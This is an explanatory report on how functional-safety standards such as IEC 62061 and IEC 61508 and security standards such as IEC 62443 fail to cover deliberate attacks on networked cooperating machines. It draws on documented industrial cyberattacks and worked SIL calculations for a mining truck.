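# Gaps between functional-safety standards and security standards for networked cooperating products

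## What do functional-safety and security standards each cover?

Functional-safety standards are engineering rules for control systems whose failure could injure someone. They set out how dependable such a system must be and how to build it so that a broken part or a programming error does not cause an accident. Security standards are rules for keeping intruders out of control systems and limiting the damage an intruder can do. The two sets of standards developed separately, under different committees, and different teams within a company often apply them. *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues, 2024) dates the first family of functional-safety standards to 1998 and security standards for industrial control to more than a decade later. The study came from the Finnish research centre VTT, and the project's partners included the mining-machine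 maker Sandvik.

The separation between functional-safety and security standards mattered little when machines were not networked. But an attacker who can send false commands to a networked machine can make it dangerous without breaking any part of it, and an accident caused this way is both a safety and a security problem.

### Harm, hazard and risk in a mine

*Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* (Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a transport system then under development for an underground mine. Several vehicles cooperate to carry material, and some can be driven either by hand or over wired and wireless networks from a control room above ground. Remote driving saves time because vehicles can start hauling after a blast before the dust and gas have cleared enough for people to enter. Once people return, they may share the tunnels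 on foot with heavy vehicles. Hänninen and colleagues expected mines in which some of these vehicles are partly autonomous to become common.

Safety engineers define harm as physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving vehicle. A hazardous situation arises when the hazard can reach somebody, for instance when a surveyor walks into a tunnel where the vehicle is moving. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a truck moving slowly through an empty tunnel is a hazard that carries little risk. Some risk always remains, and *Safety of machinery* (2023), a document from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on security for safety-related control systems, defines safety only as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

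Suppose a truck has a scanner that detects a person ahead and applies the brakes. Stopping is then a safety function, meaning one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The scanner, the logic that reads it and the brake actuators together make up the safety-related control system. If the operator above ground also has a radio emergency stop, the radio link belongs to that system too. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on this system working correctly when needed. A strong cab roof also protects the driver, but it falls outside functional safety because it has no control system that could fail. Engineers call a failure dangerous if it prevents the safety function from operating when required or makes correct operation less likely. A fault that stops the truck unnecessarily reduces the mine's production but usually hurts nobody.

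Security engineers begin with an adversary. A threat is a possible cause of an attack, and a vulnerability is a weakness that the attack can use. If the mine dismisses a contractor and forgets to cancel their password, the contractor is the threat and the working password is the vulnerability. Security engineers define risk as an expected loss, which depends on how likely a given threat is to exploit a given vulnerability and on the consequences if it does. They usually try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, and availability means that the system works when its users need it.

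Malm and colleagues point out that safety and security both define risk as a combination of likelihood and consequence. In machine safety the consequence is injury to a person, while in security it may also be a leaked production plan or a damaged reputation. They rank integrity as the security property that matters most to functional safety. An altered message can disable the stopping function, whereas a late or missing message typically triggers it.

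### The families of standards

Five standards, or series of standards, carry most of the subject.

| Standard | What it covers | Who writes it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment and risk reduction for machines of every kind | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Machine designers, at the start of a project |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry | IEC subcommittee 65A | Committees that write standards for one industry; developers of safety systems and their components |
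| IEC 62061 | Functional safety of machine control systems, graded by safety integrity level (SIL) | IEC technical committee 44 | Machine makers and integrators |
| ISO 13849 | The same subject, graded by performance level (PL) | ISO | Machine makers and integrators |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial automation and control systems | International Society of Automation (ISA), with IEC | Plant owners, integrators and component suppliers |

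A designer who follows ISO 12100 first sets the limits of the machine, which for the truck in the mine include the tunnels it may enter, how fast it may go and who may be near it. The designer then lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the standard gives a fixed order of remedies. The designer first tries to remove the hazard by design, perhaps by giving trucks and pedestrians separate tunnels, then adds technical protection such as the scanner and brakes, and finally provides information for users, such as warning signs. After each measure, the designer checks whether the risk is now low enough and whether the measure has created a new hazard. The functional-safety standards apply to the second remedy when protection depends on a control system.

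Most functional-safety standards derive from IEC 61508. Its first stated aim is to help other committees write standards for their own industries, and its second is to serve industries that have none. It covers the whole life cycle of a safety system and assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which measures how dependable the function must be. Standards for cars, railways and machines use its concepts, some unchanged and some reworked.

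Machine makers have to deal with two such descendants, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. *Towards an approach for assuring machinery safety in the IIoT-age* (Kivelä, Golder and Furmans, 2018) describes ISO 13849 as more concerned with hardware and its structure, and IEC 62061 as better suited to complex programmable systems. Both standards tie each grade to a limit on dangerous failures and require a disciplined design process that becomes stricter as the grade rises. Manufacturers often have to meet both, because customers and markets ask for different ones. IEC 62061 has an obvious appeal for the mine because its scope includes "a group of machines working together in a coordinated manner", according to the catalogue entry for the current edition (IEC, *Safety of machinery*, 2026). That scope leaves out specific measures for security.

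The IEC 62443 series came from ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, and built on older standards for office computing. Those older standards transfer badly to a plant, according to Kivelä and colleagues, because an attack on a control system has physical effects and because a plant usually ranks availability above confidentiality. The series has four groups of parts. One holds general concepts, and the other three address different people. In the mine they would divide the work roughly as follows:

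- The mining company, as owner, runs a security programme under the 2-x parts. The 2024 edition of part 2-1 grades the elements of such a programme on a four-step scale of maturity, which *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of security for industrial systems, lists as Initial, Managed, Defined and Improving.
- The integrator who connects the vehicles to the control room works from the 3-x parts. These call for dividing the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with common security needs, and conduits, the channels between them. Each zone and conduit then gets a target security level, a grade from 0 to 4 based on the attacker it must withstand.
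- The supplier of a radio or a controller follows part 4-1 for its development process and part 4-2 for the technical features of the product.

In the security lifecycle, the owner also repeats the assessment at intervals or after an incident, because new vulnerabilities appear even in equipment that nobody has modified. A safety assessment is usually repeated only after somebody modifies the machine.

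### How much weight each document carries

None of these documents is law. According to the foreword to IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), IEC publications "have the form of recommendations for international use". IEC itself does not certify anything. A standard gains force when a customer writes it into a contract, a certifier tests against it, or legislation refers to it.

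The type of document also matters, because only some types contain requirements. An International Standard has passed a vote of national committees and contains requirements that a product can meet or fail. A Technical Specification may also contain requirements, but a committee chooses this form when the subject is still developing or when it cannot yet get the agreement needed for a full standard. A Technical Report contains only information, such as a survey of current practice, and has no requirements to comply with.

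In European law, a harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested from the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to support a particular law. These bodies draft a standard or adopt an international text, and the Commission then publishes its reference in the *Official Journal*. From that day, the law presumes that a machine built to the standard meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. A maker may take another route, but must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

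IEC 62061 has this status. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cites the European version with its 2024 amendment, but not the second amendment, which IEC published in March 2026. The whole list of citations lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. Engineers follow IEC 61508 worldwide, but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) notes that it never had this status under any European product directive.

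The documents intended to connect safety and security rank below full standards. IEC TR 63069, from 2019, explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, and ISO/TR 22100-4 introduces machine makers to security. Both are Technical Reports. IEC TS 63074, the source of the definition of safety quoted above, began as a Technical Report in 2019 and became a Technical Specification in 2023. It covers attacks that could leave a machine unable to operate safely, but excludes deliberate tampering with hardware, such as rewiring. The catalogue entry for IEC 62061 still refers readers to the old Technical Report for security measures, three years after it was replaced.

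An assessor can hold a machine maker to IEC 62061, but the joint guidance binds a maker only if a contract or another document requires it. In September 2024, Malm and colleagues found no harmonised standard for machinery security. The first candidate is EN 50742, which covers protecting machines against corruption. In European machinery law, corruption means an accidental or intentional alteration of hardware, software or data that can lead to a hazardous situation. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a technical article from a supplier of compliance software, reported in October 2026 that the final draft was out for its last vote.

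### Cooperating products and the closed machine

Cooperating products are separately built machines or devices that exchange data to perform a joint task. *Safe Cooperating Cyber-Physical Systems using Wireless Communication* (Pop, Scholle and colleagues), an overview of the European research project SafeCOP, lists four traits that set them apart.

The products communicate over wireless links, which an outsider can reach without touching a cable. Several parties share responsibility. One company may build the loader and another the trucks, while a third supplies the radio network and the mine operates all of it. The group of products can change, for example when a truck goes for repair and a hired one from a different manufacturer replaces it. The surroundings are unpredictable, with rock on the road, dust in front of the sensors and people in unexpected places. *A Systematic Way to Incorporate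 Security in Safety Analysis*, by Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues, gives nearly the same list, but with connection to public or semi-public networks in place of wireless links.

Products can depend on one another to different degrees. Some exchange data only to reach a common goal. Others need data from neighbouring machines to move safely, or provide a service whose loss could put people at risk. For example, a truck that brakes when the truck in front signals a stop depends more on the data it receives for safety than one that only receives its next destination by radio.

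Safety-related products were traditionally closed and stand-alone, according to Hänninen and colleagues. A fenced-off press in a factory is an example. One company designs it and is responsible for it. Its safety signals run through cables inside the machine, its configuration stays as it was at acceptance, and an outsider has to walk up to it to interfere. An analyst at the design stage can hope to list nearly everything that might go wrong. Certification still reflects this kind of product, since a certificate is typically valid for one specific configuration, as Pop and colleagues observe.

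IEC 62061 includes groups of machines in its scope. The definition of machinery in IEC TS 63074 includes machines "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole", and the document defines an integrator who is responsible for the safety strategy. This describes a production line well, but it describes the mine only if a company takes charge of the whole. Pop and colleagues assume that nobody does in cooperating systems.

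### The gap between the two

Safety standards mostly leave out deliberate attack. They cover failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning predictable human behaviour such as ignoring the instructions. Malm and colleagues write that sabotage has been a matter for criminal law. The newest texts change this only slightly. For the third edition of IEC 61508-1, whose final vote closed on 13 November 2026, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) limits the binding requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis. An analyst must therefore ask whether somebody might attack the truck's brakes, but has to look to other documents, chiefly IEC 62443, for ways to prevent it. Security standards treat harm to people less rigorously than safety standards do, as one kind of loss among several. Hänninen and colleagues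 conclude that a product can be approved under the safety standards and still have security weaknesses that could cause an accident. They also report that assessors typically certify each vehicle in a system like the mine's on its own, without considering security threats.

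## Have attacks on control systems caused accidents?

Attacks on control systems have caused accidents, though few of these are known to have injured anyone. Since 2000, attackers have spilled sewage, wrecked industrial equipment, burst water pipes and derailed trams. In 2017, attackers got into the controllers meant to prevent accidents at a petrochemical plant. Researchers have shown on real cars and cranes that attacks could cause worse accidents.

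### Attacks that did physical damage

The earliest well-documented case is from Maroochy Shire, a rural district of Queensland, Australia, where in 2000 the council ran 142 sewage pumping stations by radio from a central control room. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, then resigned and failed to get a job with the council. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes how he drove around the district on at least 46 occasions with a computer and stolen radio equipment, sending false commands to the stations. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life.

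Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the main overflow happened on 26 March and ran along more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area. Residents were most at risk, but there are no known injuries. No automatic protection stopped the spill, and the workers the council had sent to run the pumps by hand could not prevent it. The facts are unusually well established because a court tested them. A jury convicted Boden on 30 counts, including one of causing serious environmental harm, and he received two years in prison, according to the case record in Queensland Judgments. An appeal court later set aside six convictions but did not change the sentence.

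In January 2008, a tram derailment in the Polish city of Łódź injured twelve people. Police said that a 14-year-old had converted a television remote control to switch the points, the movable rails that send a tram left or right. Four trams derailed in total. Evidently no safety function kept the points locked against the false signal. The public account rests mainly on police statements to the press.

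Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was malware built to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It infected programmable controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery, and changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Hänninen and colleagues repeat the common belief that the United States and Israel built it, which neither government has officially acknowledged. Researchers have taken the code apart, so its workings are well established. Iran appears from inspection records to have replaced roughly 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, but nobody outside the programme knows how many of them Stuxnet broke. There are no confirmed injuries.

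*Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014), the annual report of the German federal office for information security (BSI), reports that an attack caused massive damage to a steel mill in Germany. The attackers used deceptive emails to enter the mill's office network and from there reached the production networks. Control components, and then whole installations, failed more and more often, until the operators could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way. Anyone working near the furnace could have been in danger, but the report mentions no injuries. It does not name the mill, give the date of the attack or explain what protection the furnace had. According to De Tomas Colatin, in *Steel mill in Germany (2014)*, the government never disclosed the extent of the damage. BSI is a credible source, but its account is only a few sentences long and no investigation has been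 published to support it.

Most of the evidence from Iran's steel industry comes from the attackers. In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed attacks on three Iranian steelmakers and published what appeared to be security-camera footage from one of them, Khouzestan Steel. The footage shows workers leaving the area before a machine spills molten steel and a fire starts. The group wrote that it had taken care to protect innocent people. The company's chief executive said that the attack had failed and that production had not suffered. If the footage is genuine, the workers escaped injury because of the attackers' timing, and there is no public sign that a safety function helped.

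### Attacks since 2024

Many recent attacks are cruder than Stuxnet and aim at small operators. US prosecutors attribute a series of them to CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR), a group that they say Russian military intelligence founded and funded. The most dangerous was on 1 November 2024 at a meat-packing plant in Vernon, near Los Angeles. According to the indictment in *United States of America v. Victoria Eduardovna Dubranova* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a member of the group shut off the refrigeration. More than two thousand pounds of meat spoiled, and the intrusion triggered a leak of ammonia, a refrigerant toxic to breathe. The plant was evacuated for more than four hours. The indictment lists no injuries and does not state whether a gas detector or a person noticed the leak.

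Prosecutors also describe an intrusion the day before at an oil and gas company in Colorado. One member allegedly told another to raise a temperature and disarm the alarms so that the "probability of a real accident will be higher". Attackers' intentions usually have to be inferred, but this message is direct evidence that one of them wanted an accident. A few days later, according to the same indictment, a member changed the chlorination levels and other settings at a children's water park in the Netherlands.

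These are allegations, and Dubranova pleaded not guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking* gave April 2026 as the trial date. Prosecutors also allege that some of the group's publicity exaggerated what it had done, so its videos are poor evidence of damage.

In December 2024 an intruder set the water pressure to zero in the Danish village of Tureby, cutting off 450 homes. Workers restarted the pumps, but the next day the pressure surged and underground pipes burst. The chairman of the local water committee went to the pumping station and found the pump running out of control. The password had been 1234. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, also lists a factory in Catalonia where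 production equipment malfunctioned and a fire broke out. That case may be more serious for workers, but the summary gives no details of the fire or any injuries.

Two attacks in 2025 did less harm than they might have. In April, somebody opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing water for about four hours before staff noticed. The river below could have carried far more water, so nobody was in danger. The head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. In December, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The sites lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, according to Poland's national incident-response team, CERT Polska.

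The largest cyberattack with physical effects in 2026 was on supermarket refrigerators. In the early hours of 12 October, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets (ABC News, *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing*, 2026). Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and one chain, Intermarché, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. The attackers had remotely started the defrost function, according to Martin's *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (2026). Defrosting is a normal refrigerator function, so the attack did not require any part to fail. It hit hundreds of sites within hours because they used the same kind of controller.

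More supermarkets across Europe suffered similar attacks around the start of November, according to Dataminr's *Expanded Refrigeration Control System Attacks* (2026). *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* (Okunytė, 2026) reported that 13,000 systems were still vulnerable. The main danger to people was spoiled food, which the shops threw away. The spoiled stock is well documented, but the only evidence of the attackers' identity is their own claim.

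Other attacks in 2026 interrupted work without any reported damage. A British power plant shut down for four days, according to *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap*, a blog post by Nozomi Networks, which sells industrial security products. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the township lost remote monitoring of its water and sewers in July but kept both services running safely.

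### Attacks on safety systems

A petrochemical plant usually has two sets of controllers. One runs the process, and the other, the safety instrumented system, shuts the process down if pressures or temperatures become dangerous. An attacker who takes over the process controllers can push the plant towards an accident, but the safety controllers should still prevent one unless the attacker has taken them over too.

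In 2017 attackers reached the Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers at a plant in Saudi Arabia. They broke into a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers and installed malware, now known as Triton, that let them change what the controllers did. In August some of the controllers went into their safe state and shut the plant down, which led to the malware's discovery.

The security company FireEye investigated the shutdown and explained it in a report that December. Each controller has several processors that run the same program and compare results to detect a fault in any one of them. The altered program failed that comparison, and the controller reacted as it would to a hardware fault. FireEye concluded that the attackers had probably shut the plant down by mistake while preparing to cause physical damage. No one was hurt, and the plant lost only production. If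 the attackers had succeeded, workers could have faced a fire, an explosion or a release of toxic gas with no automatic shutdown.

A safety mechanism designed to catch faults therefore stopped the harm, but it worked because the attackers made an error. A better-written change might have left the controllers unable to act while they appeared healthy. The technical facts are well supported because several companies, including Schneider Electric, have examined the malware. The attackers' identity is less certain. A US indictment unsealed in March 2022 charges an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, but no court has tried him.

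Stuxnet had done something similar years earlier. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the control-system specialist Ralph Langner showed that one version fed recorded readings from normal operation to the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure, while the real pressure rose. That system mainly protected equipment, but the same method would hide a dangerous condition from a safety function that protects people.

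### Demonstrations by researchers

In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet, through its entertainment system, while a journalist was driving it. They cut the car's drive on a motorway, and it lost speed in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the car slid into a ditch. The journalist had agreed to the test and was unharmed. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse, because the parking function they were misusing had limits of its own. This reduced the danger, but nothing in the car prevented the loss of drive or brakes. The facts are well established, since the two researchers published a long technical paper and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in response.

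Cranes present a more direct risk to people working nearby. In 2019 the security company Trend Micro published tests of radio remote controls from seven manufacturers, some done on working sites with the owners' consent. The researchers made machines obey commands the operator had not given. They could also keep a machine out of use by repeatedly triggering its emergency stop. A crane that moves unexpectedly could crush someone or drop its load on them. The emergency stop would offer limited protection if its signal used the same radio link as the attacker. Nobody was hurt in the tests, and there is no well-documented case of a criminal using the method on a crane.

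An attack can also spread from one machine to the next. Miller and Valasek pointed out that a compromised Jeep could search the mobile network for other vulnerable cars and infect them without any action by their owners, but they did not try it. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a similar weakness in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An infected robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and take them over. Their work showed the vulnerability in real products, but no outbreak has been publicly reported. The risk matters for cooperating products because they work close to one another and are often the same model.

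### How common are such accidents?

Of the attacks described above, only the one in Łódź has reported injuries, and none has a reported death. These counts include only what became public, and the public record is patchy. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector*, which a committee of engineers compiled in 2020, found that no comprehensive public collection of incidents existed even for that one industry. BSI reported the attack on the German mill in December 2014. Soon afterwards, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, could identify only one other public example of physical damage of that kind in its case study *German Steelworks Facility*.

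Owners have reasons to keep quiet about attacks, such as embarrassment, liability and fear of inviting another one. In 2014 German companies had no general duty to report serious incidents to BSI. BSI cited a survey on industrial espionage in which victims brought in outside experts or government bodies in only about a quarter of cases, and went to the police or prosecutors in five percent. These figures may not apply to sabotage, because a burst pipe is harder to hide than a stolen file, though the cause of the burst may be easy to hide or miss.

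The Maroochy case shows that an attack can look like an equipment failure. The council first suspected faults in its new equipment and had the contractor reinstall it. The system kept no log of commands, so engineers had little evidence to work with, and according to Idaho National Laboratory they took nearly two months to confirm human interference. An accident investigator who finds a failed pump and no log might never look for an attacker.

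Accidents can also be mistaken for attacks. In 2021 officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had tried to raise the amount of caustic soda in the town's drinking water to a dangerous level. An operator had noticed the change and reversed it. Two years later the former city manager said an employee had probably made the change by accident, and the FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. Many lists of attacks still include the case.

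Surveys include incidents that never reach the news. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reported that a third of organisations running industrial control systems had experienced an incident, after the largest one-year rise SANS had recorded. But these incidents need not involve any physical effect or injury, so the figure is not an accident rate.

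The small number of injury cases would make any rate very uncertain even if the record were complete. If attacks causing injury happened independently and at a constant average rate, and Łódź was the only one between 2000 and 2026, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one such attack every five years to one every thousand years. But attacks are not independent, because attackers copy methods that work, and their rate is not constant, because political events can set off a series of attacks, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did. There is also no agreed way to count attacks. The French refrigeration attack could be one event or 700, and nobody knows how many machines worldwide are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

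## Why does a SIL calculation not cover deliberate attack?

A SIL calculation estimates how often a safety function will fail dangerously because parts wear out or break by chance. Engineers can measure the rates of these failures, but they have no comparable rate for attacks, which come in bursts and depend on what attackers want. Under IEC 62061, the designer first works out how dependable the safety function must be and then checks whether the design is that dependable, but neither stage includes a term for an attacker.

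### Setting the required SIL

Suppose a truck in the mine approaches a blind junction. A scanner on the tunnel wall detects people around the corner and signals the truck by radio to stop. To find the SIL this safety function needs, the designer scores four aspects of the risk. The scales below come from *IEC 62061*, a guide in which Pilz, a German maker of safety controls, explains the standard's 2021 edition. The scores for the truck are illustrative.

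| Factor | Scale | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (Se) | 1 = first aid; 2 = needs a medical practitioner; 3 = broken limb or lost finger; 4 = death, or loss of an eye or arm | 4 |
| Frequency and duration of exposure (Fr) | From 1 (less than once a year) to 5 (at least once an hour); stays of more than ten minutes score one point higher, up to 5 | 5 |
| Probability of the hazardous event (Pr) | 1 = negligible; 2 = rarely; 3 = possible; 4 = likely; 5 = very high | 3 |
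| Chance of avoiding or limiting harm (Av) | 1 = probable; 3 = rarely; 5 = impossible | 3 |

An exposure score of 5 fits people who work at the junction every day for more than ten minutes at a time. An avoidance score of 3 fits a narrow tunnel with little room to step aside.

The designer adds the last three scores to get the class of probability of harm:

Cl = Fr + Pr + Av = 5 + 3 + 3 = 11

Severity stays out of the sum and selects the row of a matrix. Lundteigen, in a course chapter on machinery safety from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the matrix of the 2021 edition as follows:

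| Severity | Class 3–4 | Class 5–7 | Class 8–10 | Class 11–13 | Class 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| 3 | – | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 2 | – | – | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 1 | – | – | – | Other measures | SIL 1 |

"Other measures" means the risk needs some reduction, but the designer does not have to build the function to IEC 62061. A dash means no safety function is necessary.

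Severity 4 and class 11 give SIL 3, but this result depends heavily on the designer's judgement. If the designer had rated the event as rare instead of possible, the class would have been 10 and the required level SIL 2, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures. The scoring method is in an informative annex, so a designer may use a different one.

### Checking the design

The design must have a low enough rate of random dangerous failures and an architecture that tolerates faults, and its developers must have taken specified precautions against their own mistakes.

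The first test uses the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Each SIL has a band:

| Level | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | About 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | About 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | About 1,100 to 11,000 years |

IEC 61508 goes up to SIL 4, but IEC 62061 stops at SIL 3. Lundteigen suggests this is probably because people interact with machines too much for human error to stay within the limits of SIL 4.

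The designer divides the safety function into subsystems. The truck fails to stop if any one of them fails, so the designer adds their PFH values. These figures are also illustrative:

| Subsystem | PFH |
|---|---|
| Scanner | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logic | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Radio link | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Brakes | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is in the SIL 3 band and means one dangerous failure in about 15 million hours, or 1,700 years. No truck will last that long, but the figure is a rate, so a mine with 50 such functions would have a dangerous failure about every 35 years on average. Even then, the failure would hurt someone only if they were in the truck's path before anyone noticed it.

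The rates come from tests and experience. For a part that wears with use, such as an electrical switch, the manufacturer states the number of operations after which 10 percent of a sample have failed dangerously, known as B10D. The mean time to a dangerous failure is then

MTTF_D = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

In one of Lundteigen's examples, a heavy-duty switch has a B10D of two million operations and operates 350,400 times a year, about once a minute over a 16-hour day. Its mean time to a dangerous failure is 57 years. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which holds only if somebody replaces parts before they wear out. Lundteigen suggests replacing them about every ten years.

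Redundancy lowers the rate. Suppose that the truck has two brake valves and that either can stop it. For such a pair, Lundteigen gives the formula

PFH = ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

Here λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in one valve, and T is the time between inspections. β is the share of failures that affect both valves through a common cause, such as dirty hydraulic fluid. The designer estimates β from a checklist in the standard, from the manufacturer's documents or from a data handbook.

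With a λ of 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a β of 10 percent and yearly inspections, the first term is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ and the second is 3.9 × 10⁻⁸. They add up to the 4 × 10⁻⁸ in the table. Common causes account for about 97 percent of the brakes' PFH because two independent failures in the same year are very unlikely. With only one valve, the whole function would have a PFH of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ and reach only SIL 2.

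The second test limits the SIL that a subsystem can claim, however good its failure data look. It depends on two properties. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults the subsystem can have and still do its job, which is one for the pair of valves. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that either leave the machine safe or are dangerous but caught by diagnostics:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_D)

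In this formula λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_D the rate of all dangerous failures, and λ_DD the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect. Pilz lists the resulting limits:

| Safe failure fraction | No fault tolerated | One fault tolerated | Two faults tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not permitted, except with well-tried components | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
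| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

The two valves need a safe failure fraction of at least 90 percent to reach SIL 3. A single valve would need 99 percent.

The third test concerns systematic faults, which are mistakes in the specification, design, software or installation. If a programmer gets a braking distance wrong, every truck with that program has the same fault from its first day, and the fault has no failure rate to put into the PFH. IEC 62061 therefore requires modular design, coding rules, testing, documentation, control of changes, and checks by people with a stated degree of independence. The 2025 voting draft of IEC 61508-1 states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a developer who meets all the requirements to claim to have reached the target failure rate.

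### What an attacker changes

A valve that fails at random will most likely fail when nobody is near the truck, but an attacker with access to the truck's camera could wait until somebody is. The scoring stage has the same weakness because the designer scores each factor separately. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), which explains the reasoning behind such methods, includes the logical independence of the parameters among its basic principles. An attacker who waits for a person to enter a narrow stretch of tunnel violates that principle by making the event more likely and escape harder at the same time.

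A designer could try to allow for this by raising the scores. With probability and avoidance both at 5, the truck's class rises from 11 to 15, but the required level stays at SIL 3 because the matrix goes no higher. A less critical function might move from SIL 1 to SIL 2. The manufacturer would then fit more dependable hardware and improve its development process. This could remove some software errors an attacker might use, but the manufacturer could still leave the remote-access password unchanged.

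Redundancy also loses much of its value against an attack. The calculation assumes that only 10 percent of valve failures affect both valves (β = 10 percent), but a false command to release the brakes can reach both at once. Setting β to 100 percent would raise the PFH of the whole function to about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, the same as with one valve. That figure would still be misleading, because it includes how often valves break but leaves out how often somebody sends false commands. Using valves and controllers from different manufacturers would make the attack harder, unless one engineering workstation can reprogram both channels.

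The estimate for the fleet of one dangerous failure every 35 years also assumes that the 50 functions fail independently. If all the trucks run the same software, one vulnerability could disable every stopping function in a single night. The refrigerators in the French supermarkets had the same weakness.

Past performance is a poor guide to the risk of attack. If thousands of valves have worked for ten years, the next valve of the same type will probably work too, but ten years without an attack on a controller may only mean that nobody has tried. The risk to an unchanged controller can rise sharply on the day a researcher publishes a vulnerability or a criminal starts selling a tool that exploits it.

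A safety certificate also depends on the design staying as the manufacturer validated it. Under IEC 61508-3, the part on software, a change starts with an authorised request and an analysis of its effect on safety. The developer then returns to the appropriate development stage, repeats every later step and has the product certified again. An attacker who rewrites the truck's stopping logic skips this process, leaving the truck with software that the PFH calculation did not cover.

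This procedure can also delay fixing a vulnerability. Connected devices need constant updates to stay secure, which Kivelä and colleagues identify as a problem for the traditional way of developing safety software. If an update takes months to certify, the mine must run its trucks with a known vulnerability, disconnect them, or stop work.

Attacks resemble systematic faults in that neither has a usable failure rate. Many vulnerabilities are programming mistakes, and careful design and testing will remove some of them. But a mistake that matters only under a rare combination of inputs may stay harmless for the truck's whole life if nobody is looking for it. An attacker searches for that combination and supplies it. Safety tests mostly check that the software does what the specification requires, so they can miss an extra command that nobody specified.

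### Safety measures that still help

Several ordinary safety measures also make attacks harder or less harmful, although the PFH does not reflect this. The most robust are those that an attacker cannot change over the network, such as a mechanical governor that caps the truck's speed, or an emergency-stop button wired directly into the power circuit so that it works whatever the software does. However, these measures protect only against hazards the designer foresaw, and somebody with tools and access to the truck can bypass them.

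A function that stops the truck when the radio signal disappears protects people against jamming, but an attacker can still halt production by blocking the signal. The function also doesn't protect against a forged message that looks genuine. The radio link's PFH of 1 × 10⁻⁹ covers only accidental transmission errors that the safety communication protocol fails to catch, not forged messages.

Diagnostics can catch attacks that happen to look like faults, as they did at the Saudi petrochemical plant, but replayed readings like those Stuxnet used can defeat them. A second sensor with its own wiring would make this harder, provided the attacker cannot reach it over the same network.

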